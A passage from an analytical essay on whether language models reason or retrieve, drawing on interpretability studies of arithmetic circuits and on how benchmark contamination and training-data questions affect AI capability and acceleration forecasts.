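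The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as "grokking". By studying the parameters, the researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number at an angle on a circle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer c roughly by

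score(c) = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4. Deleting these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved its predictions.

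The researchers then checked when the network began to use this method. During the first 1,400 passes, it learned the training sums without using the five frequencies, so it must have memorized the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting those frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training sums, though the intact network still got them right. Its predictions on unseen sums improved only later, as training removed what it had memorized.

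A corpus search would have given the same result at every stage of training, since the data contained each training sum with its answer throughout. Testing the network on unseen sums after 9,000 passes would have suggested that it had only memorized, even though the general method had already formed.

The training settings also mattered. Without weight decay or a similar constraint on its parameters, the network never began to generalize.

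Networks trained on the same data can also learn different general methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59. Some networks used what the researchers call the Clock method, adding angles as Nanda's network did. Others used the Pizza method, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza method works. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the center as the midpoint between 6 and 7, and both pairs add up to 1 o'clock. The line therefore identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center whatever their sum. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when the researchers restricted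 it to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

The method a network learned depended on details such as its width and how it used attention. The networks had the same training data, so no one could have predicted the method by searching the data.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to certain numbers, and several groups together leave only one. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

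Whether two networks have the same mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. For the dispute over reasoning, a less detailed description seems more useful, as long as it distinguishes methods like Clock and Pizza from a memorized list. The difference between Clock and Pizza matters less, just as Block's Martians are intelligent even though they process information differently from us.

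### How language models do arithmetic

Language models do ordinary arithmetic in a less tidy way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out their working. The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified as important accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

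Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more probable. The model produces the answer only by combining the effects of many such neurons. As a hypothetical example, suppose other neurons make three kinds of numbers more probable: even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The only number from 150 to 180 that meets all three conditions is 158.

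When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. It fell less on other prompts. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

A corpus search could show whether "226 − 68 = 158" was in the training data, but not whether the model answers it with rules that also apply to many other sums. Influence scores would not show this either, because such rules and a general algorithm could produce the same pattern of influence. In both cases, many documents could each have a slight influence on many questions, much as Ruis and colleagues found for procedural documents and slope questions.

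Heuristics and algorithms are also less distinct than they sound. The invented example works much like the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and would be a good algorithm if every rule applied whenever it should. Llama's rules are less reliable. When the smaller model answered wrongly, plenty of neurons still matched the problem, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply numbers that wrap around seemed to use a messier method than networks trained to add them. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the method looked messier because of the mathematical tool researchers had used to study it. The paper reports that the networks turn multiplication into addition. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents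 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics themselves. The models they studied read numbers such as 226 as a single token, and they warn that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The model adds along parallel paths, one of which estimates the size of the sum while another determines its last digit. In an example from an online review of the paper, part of the network responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the 90s and a last digit of 5 together give 95. Even if the training data contains this sum many times, searching it could not reveal these paths.

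Evidence from inside the model sometimes agrees with evidence from the data. When Anthropic asked a model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The answer surely appears in the training text in each language, so searching that text could not show whether the model had separate memories or a shared mechanism. Influence scores had already suggested a shared mechanism. Grosse and colleagues found that English text affected answers in other languages more in larger models. Anthropic also reports more shared circuitry in larger models.

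### Tracing part of a model to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence by applying influence functions to individual parts of a model. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

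Instead of a document's effect on the model's answer, Chen and colleagues estimated how a document z affects a measure f of the head's behavior:

influence on the head = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients and the Hessian H cover only the head's own parameters. The researchers tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when these heads form. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads during that period. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random texts had little effect.

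Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files, and some were nonsense strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Someone searching for text that helps a model learn to use context would be unlikely to look for these. Artificial text with similar patterns raised the measured strength of the heads by 10% to 16% in the four models.

However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the influential texts or repeated them. They grew noticeably even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training examples during the critical period. So different data can also produce the same mechanism.

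The method also requires researchers to know in advance which part of the model to study and what it does. Copying a name is far simpler than solving a problem. The scores also leave out text that affects the head only through earlier parts of the network. Chen and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them, so the causal evidence comes only from much smaller models. Researchers could next trace the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, to learn whether they come from worked solutions or from everyday text such as price lists.

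### Højer's argument that models only match patterns

Højer argues that language models are not genuine reasoners, based on a general description of what they compute. A model gives next-token probabilities for every possible context, which makes it a Markov kernel in mathematical terms. Because the vocabulary and context length are limited, a gigantic table could list all these probabilities. On this view, apparent logic is just a regularity in the table that comes from the training text.

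Højer suggests measuring how closely a model respects logic. If t(x) is a rewording of x that preserves its logic, the change in the model's predictions is

change = ½ × sum over tokens of |P(token | x) − P(token | t(x))|

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording and 0.8 to the other, and otherwise answers "no", its change is 0.1. A perfectly consistent model would always have a change of 0. A model that follows a rule of logic should also give the rule's conclusion a probability close to 1. Højer plans experiments on small models but does not report any.

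The Markov kernel description is correct, but it fits too many systems to identify the process a system uses. A pocket calculator is also a Markov kernel, one that gives its answer a probability of 1. Nanda's network was a Markov kernel both when it had only memorized its training sums and when it could add.

A model also cannot store the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts. The model has to calculate each row as needed, and people who define reasoning by process want to know how it does so.

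Højer has better support for the claim that training does not enforce logical consistency. That is a good reason to check a model's conclusions, but it does not show that the model lacks a general method. Nanda's network was not taught about circles or angles, yet it learned a method that works for almost every sum. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker rewards valid proofs directly, though it does not guarantee that the model will be consistent.

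Højer also says that measurements of consistency would show only how stable the kernel is. If so, even a perfectly consistent model would not count as reasoning, and no result could refute the argument. The argument then amounts to a proposal to say "inference" instead of "reasoning", which may make researchers' language clearer but doesn't help predict which problems a model can solve.

### People make similar mistakes

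Critics often treat inconsistent answers as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people are any more consistent. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose between two ways to fill in a blank. In one scenario, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so it should get colder, not warmer.

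People chose correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma 4 12B scored only 61%, but its answers best matched people's. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy across 22 groups of questions (11 scenario categories with two question formats each).

Details that should not matter had a large effect on people's answers. 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but less than 1% said the same about stew on the table. Carelessness does not fully explain such errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again.

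Some of these answers may be sensible interpretations of an odd story. Someone who hears about stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, just as a solver may assume that small kiwis don't count. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

They then looked inside the models for the source of the similarity. Some attention heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of Ali. Others responded mainly to relations that affect the answer, such as north or south. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads made less difference than switching off random ones. The pattern was similar across the 15 models they examined this way.

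Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. The evidence for these models is fairly good, but the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where switching off a head can disrupt everything that follows, and the random heads used for comparison did not come from matching layers. The experiment also does more to explain why some models resemble people than why the best ones are more accurate.

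The conclusion about people is weaker because no one disabled parts of the participants' brains. It relies on inferring a similar process from similar behavior, and Block's machine shows how risky that inference is. The study still makes it hard to use sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that a model does not reason, because by that standard most of the participants were not reasoning either.

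### Competence and performance

A common reply is that people know better and just make mistakes. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system's mechanisms would allow it to do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Block discusses Noam Chomsky's claim that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only things like limited memory, boredom and death prevent them. Block points out that this claim needs a theory of how the mind works internally, because it requires separating the language mechanism from the memory that limits it.

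Nanda's network shows that a model's competence can differ from its performance. For thousands of training passes, the network did badly on unseen sums. But when the researchers kept only the part of its output that used the five frequencies, its predictions were already improving. The network was learning to add while what it had memorized still made its answers worse.

Without this kind of evidence, either side can use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away any result that contradicts its view. Defenders of the procedure view can blame every wrong answer on the prompt, the way the model splits numbers into tokens or a lack of room to write out the steps, while defenders of the retrieval view can dismiss every right answer as performance without competence.

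People also apply the distinction unevenly. Lupyan found in earlier work that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. Hardly anyone would say that these people don't know what an even number is, but many would say so of a model that made the same mistake.

The claim that a model has a competence its errors hide can be tested if its defender names the obstacle in advance and someone removes it. For the altered riddles, the obstacle could be the lack of extended reasoning. If the models still failed with extended reasoning turned on, its absence could no longer explain their failures. Someone who thinks a model answers correctly without competence should likewise predict which altered questions it will get wrong, and accept the result if it gets them right.

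## How training data evidence enters capability forecasts

AI capability forecasters usually measure past progress and extend it into the future. Training data evidence matters at both steps. If part of a test was in the models' training data, their scores may have risen faster than their abilities. When extending the trend, a forecaster who thinks models learn general methods will expect progress in one field to spread to others, while one who thinks they retrieve stored material will expect little progress where data is scarce. Forecasts are about how models will do on new work, so the relevant sense of "reasoning" is generality.

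### How contamination changes a trend

Call the score a model would get on equally hard questions it has not seen its true score. Then

measured score = true score + inflation

Suppose the true score rises from 50 to 60 in a year, and a forecaster extends the measured trend in a straight line to see when it will reach 90. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Inflation | Measured score | Measured gain | Further years until 90 |
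|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, then 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 in both years | 55, then 65 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5, then 15 | 55, then 75 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 15, then 5 | 65, then 65 | 0 | Never |

If scores stay inflated by 5 points, the forecaster gets the rate of progress right but overestimates the current level, so the forecast is only half a year early. If inflation grows from 5 to 15 points, progress looks twice as fast as it really is, and the forecaster expects a result in nine months that will take three years. If inflation shrinks, perhaps because a developer has started cleaning its data properly, real progress could be completely hidden.

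Benchmark scores can become more inflated because the questions stay the same while text about them accumulates. People post solutions, translate the questions and write similar exercises, and developers generate millions of practice problems. Larger models also memorize more from the same number of copies. But if other text grows faster, the test becomes a smaller share of the corpus, so a larger corpus does not always mean more inflation.

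There is also a limit to how long inflation can keep growing. Recall helps only with questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so if it is equally likely to recall easy and hard questions,

inflation = share of questions recalled × (100 − true score)

In the third row of the table, the share recalled has to rise from 10% to 37.5% in one year. A rise that large could happen if the test leaked into a late stage of training, but it could not happen every year. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for a sudden jump on one old benchmark than for a long rise across many benchmarks.

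Many current forecasts depend on whether progress has sped up, and contamination affects this differently:

apparent acceleration = (true gain now + growth in inflation now) ÷ (true gain before + growth in inflation before)

Contamination creates a false acceleration only when the score inflation it causes starts to grow faster. If the true gain is 10 points a year and inflation also grows by 10 points a year, measured progress is twice as fast as true progress but doesn't accelerate. If the true gain then doubles to 20 points a year while inflation keeps growing by 10, measured progress rises from 20 to 30 points a year, so a real doubling looks like a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

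Forecasters combine many tests to avoid depending on any one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. If one benchmark's questions leak into training data, such an index changes little, but leaks from most of the benchmarks can inflate it. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's own index of this kind grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The growth sped up in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. More reinforcement learning may have made models more capable, but it also gave test questions another way to enter training data. For example, copies of logic puzzles from a benchmark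 ended up in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses an index of mathematics benchmarks that combines the public MATH problems with the mostly unpublished ones in FrontierMath. Plotting the two sets separately would provide a matched comparison over time. If improvement had accelerated on the public problems but not on the unpublished ones, contamination would be the likely explanation.

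### Measures that leaked questions affect less

One alternative is to test models on private text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the basic process behind modern AI is training a model to predict, and therefore compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki proposes tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

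Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives each correct token grew by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

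The test text was never public, so public copies can't explain this. However, the models may have seen near-copies of it if OpenAI trains on other parts of its codebase. Only OpenAI can check whether it does, and whether the amount of such training changed in 2026.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He responded in December with his own company's figures. The table shows some of the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) took from his article. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

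| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The gap between loss and index could be a real gain from reinforcement learning, or it could partly result from training on problems like those in the benchmarks. Loss and the index have different weaknesses, so a speed-up in both is more convincing than a speed-up in only one.

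New problems also avoid leaked answers, and the recent mathematical proofs are the most impressive example. These proofs are less useful for measuring how fast models are improving, because nobody can say how much harder one open problem is than another. A new set of unpublished questions each year would be better if every set were equally difficult, but that is hard to ensure.

The third alternative is to measure work inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. These benchmarks are also running out of hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting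 how much of the company's research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Daily work at an AI company involves private code and experiments that nobody has run before, so a model's training data will seldom contain the whole answer to a task. But outsiders have to trust the company's choice of tasks and its judgment of whether the model succeeded.

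### Uneven progress at OpenAI

The two views of reasoning lead to different forecasts. If models blend stored examples, they should improve fastest in fields where developers have the most worked examples, and each new field will need its own data. If they learn general methods, training in one field should improve their performance in others, including those with little data.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows these predictions to be compared with real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated in November 2026 that, without human help, its coding agents succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers).

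A simple version of the retrieval view seems to predict the reverse, because programmers have published a lot of serving code, while few people outside the large developers have supervised the training of a leading model. A defender of the retrieval view could reply that OpenAI has years of private training logs and may have used them to train its agents. The procedure view doesn't easily explain the other figure, because an agent with a general ability to program should be able to write serving code too.

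Task difficulty may explain the difference better than either view. If 70% of monitoring tasks involved runs in which nothing went wrong, for example, an agent that always reported "no problem" would succeed 70% of the time. Serving code has no comparable default answer, because it has to work, run fast and fit into a large existing system. People's abilities are also uneven, and many good mathematicians would do badly at writing serving code.

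The changes over time are a little more informative. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. If training had only added more short, familiar solutions, success would probably have improved less on the longer tasks. But the two groups may cover the same subjects, and researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, so this is weak evidence for the procedure view.

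To find out whether data limits progress, researchers would need to compare fields that are equally difficult but have different amounts of data, as the cipher experiments did with common and rare shifts. OpenAI could also test this directly by training an agent on 10,000 additional serving tasks and checking whether it gets better at other work, such as designing experiments. If it improved only at serving code, forecasters should expect that each kind of work they want to predict will need its own data collection.

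A jump in a general index doesn't by itself show that skills transfer between tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for a sudden rise in Anthropic's scores. The company may have caught up after lagging behind, or used an unusually large increase in computing power. AI may have made its researchers more productive. Or its models may be learning general skills for working as agents, in which case Todd would expect the acceleration to continue. Only the last explanation depends on transfer between tasks.

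### What current forecasters assume

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public figure comes from AECI scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

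METR considers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation involves contamination, or something close to it. If inflation in other developers' scores was already growing rapidly before October 2025, the earlier trend was too steep, and a real acceleration would look too small, as in the 30 ÷ 20 example. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 is too high. Public scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

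Besides this index, METR relied on internal data about pretraining, reinforcement learning and unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included. With public models only, someone could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate.

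METR also guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project based a large revision on this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number:

speed-up from AI = 1 + AI's share × (total acceleration − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

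With the 1.4 for all developers instead, the result would be 1.32. AI's share is uncertain as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Doubling labor alone multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling both multiplies it by 2, so labor accounts for 46% of the extra speed. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is under half, which would lower the speed-up from AI to about 1.4 even if METR's 1.9 is correct.

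Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than use the world's best ones without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives a date in the second half of 2027, while extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

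None of the methods in their summary uses contamination as an input. This is reasonable for the methods that rely on work inside companies, since leaked benchmark answers are little help with that work. Three months earlier, the same group had already started moving away from benchmarks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knew what score on METR's task-length measure would correspond to a fully automated programmer.

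The forecasts depend much more on the second route. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not extend to more complicated real-world work. Choosing a research direction has no known answer to check against, and a company may not learn for months whether it chose well. If models learn general methods from tasks with clear answers, the AI Futures dates are plausible. If each skill needs its own examples, research taste could lag well behind programming. A forecaster has to take a position on this, even if the forecast never mentions training data.

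### Better algorithms or better data?

Kaplan wrote in a December article that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. One reason to believe him is that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. If models got much better without a matching increase in computing power, something else must have improved.

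The label "algorithmic" can be misleading because estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains from better training data. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines progress as how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the new model using the old model's algorithms. By this measure, a model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient represents a fourfold improvement. Cleaner text or better practice problems also make the model more efficient, and the estimate counts these gains as algorithmic unless someone holds the training data fixed.

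Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold, while the title of a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests it might be sixtyfold. A commenter objected that the higher estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Measuring from an inefficient model makes later progress look faster. Later developers can also train on text written by stronger models, which gives them better data rather than a better algorithm.

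How much a technique improves efficiency can also depend on the scale of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. No single number would describe how much that technique improved AI.

Some advances belong in both categories. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch in 2022 to the "Chinchilla" ratio of text to parameters as the correction of a mistake. It was a discovery about training, and it showed that developers should use more data. Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify, because developers supply the problems and the checker, but the model writes the solutions it learns from.

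In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve after pretraining. Among open reasoning models whose base versions predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress in open models may therefore come from later training, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to private models. The estimate also doesn't distinguish the effect of better reinforcement learning methods from that of better practice problems.

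A developer could separate the effects of algorithms and data by training with the old and new algorithms on both the old and new data, and measuring efficiency in all four cases. Suppose the new algorithms alone make training 3 times as efficient, the new data alone 1.5 times, and the two together 6 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the gain and data for 23%. The other 16% appears only when the two are combined, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

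No company has published such a comparison for a leading model, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of its progress comes from better data. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, with spending on data and training compute making up the rest. The experiments on smaller models suggest that better data could be a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. For example, simple cleaning of the scanned books used for talkie more than doubled how efficiently models learned from them, with no change to the learning algorithm. Ordinary web text needs less cleaning than old scans, so the gain from cleaning it is probably smaller.

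For a forecast, it is more useful to know whether developers have to produce new data for each field. If they do, AI will advance fastest where problems are easy to generate and answers are easy to check. A better general algorithm would raise performance in every field at once, including those where checking an answer takes years.

### Tests that skeptics set

Clear predictions are useful because people commit to them before they know the outcome. In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not pass three of five tests by 2029. The tests were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and converting "arbitrary proofs" from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. He added that gluing together code from existing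 libraries would not count as passing the coding test, which rules out one kind of retrieval.

Marcus's 2022 test about proofs looks close to settled, though its deadline is still three years away. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to include a great deal of published number theory that no one had formalized before. Marcus could still argue that the test is unmet because it specifies "arbitrary" proofs, and success on one huge project does not guarantee success on any proof someone might choose. His main reservation about the Riemann proof was that it contains no new techniques. That may be true, but the test required only translation into checkable form, so he is now applying a harder standard.

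François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, introduced in 2019, to exclude memorized answers. Each puzzle shows a few examples of colored grids being transformed, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The organizers keep some of the puzzles private. Chollet argued that language models would do badly because they could not adapt to truly new tasks, and his prediction held for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

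In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen, but he said it was not AGI because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which share the test's format, but the test puzzles themselves were new. The result is good evidence that o3 can generalize within a narrow type of problem, and strong evidence against the claim that models of this kind can only recall answers.

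Chollet has since released harder versions. The third consists of small interactive games, and OpenAI reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on it, one of which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. A model may therefore score low on these games because it can't access its earlier reasoning, even if it has the ability to solve them. Chollet had already planned to keep releasing new tests until nobody could find puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

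Kambhampati's disguised block-stacking puzzles, which GPT-4 had failed to solve, had a similar history. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The large remaining gap fits his view that familiar wording matters, but o1-preview solved far more of the disguised puzzles than the earlier models he had tested. He responded by treating reasoning models as a different kind of system from ordinary language models. That is defensible because their training differs, but it also means we can learn little from his earlier results about the models people use now.

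### Forecasts by people who expected fast progress

Optimists' records are mixed too. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive by 2027.

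By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved later, to late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought it forward to mid-2028. In November the group wrote that the speed-up METR had measured, if correct, was five months ahead of the original scenario. The scenario had still come closer to this result than the more careful model that replaced it. The group admitted that the speed-up was unexpected under that model, whose most aggressive version had given it less than a 4% chance less than three months before.

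Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, usefully described what fast progress would look like and then checked whether it had happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that very fast progress might have meant models that could complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Models could not do this, but the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt later expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which was too low if METR is right.

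The next large test is the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. It will be harder to judge than a score on ARC because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.
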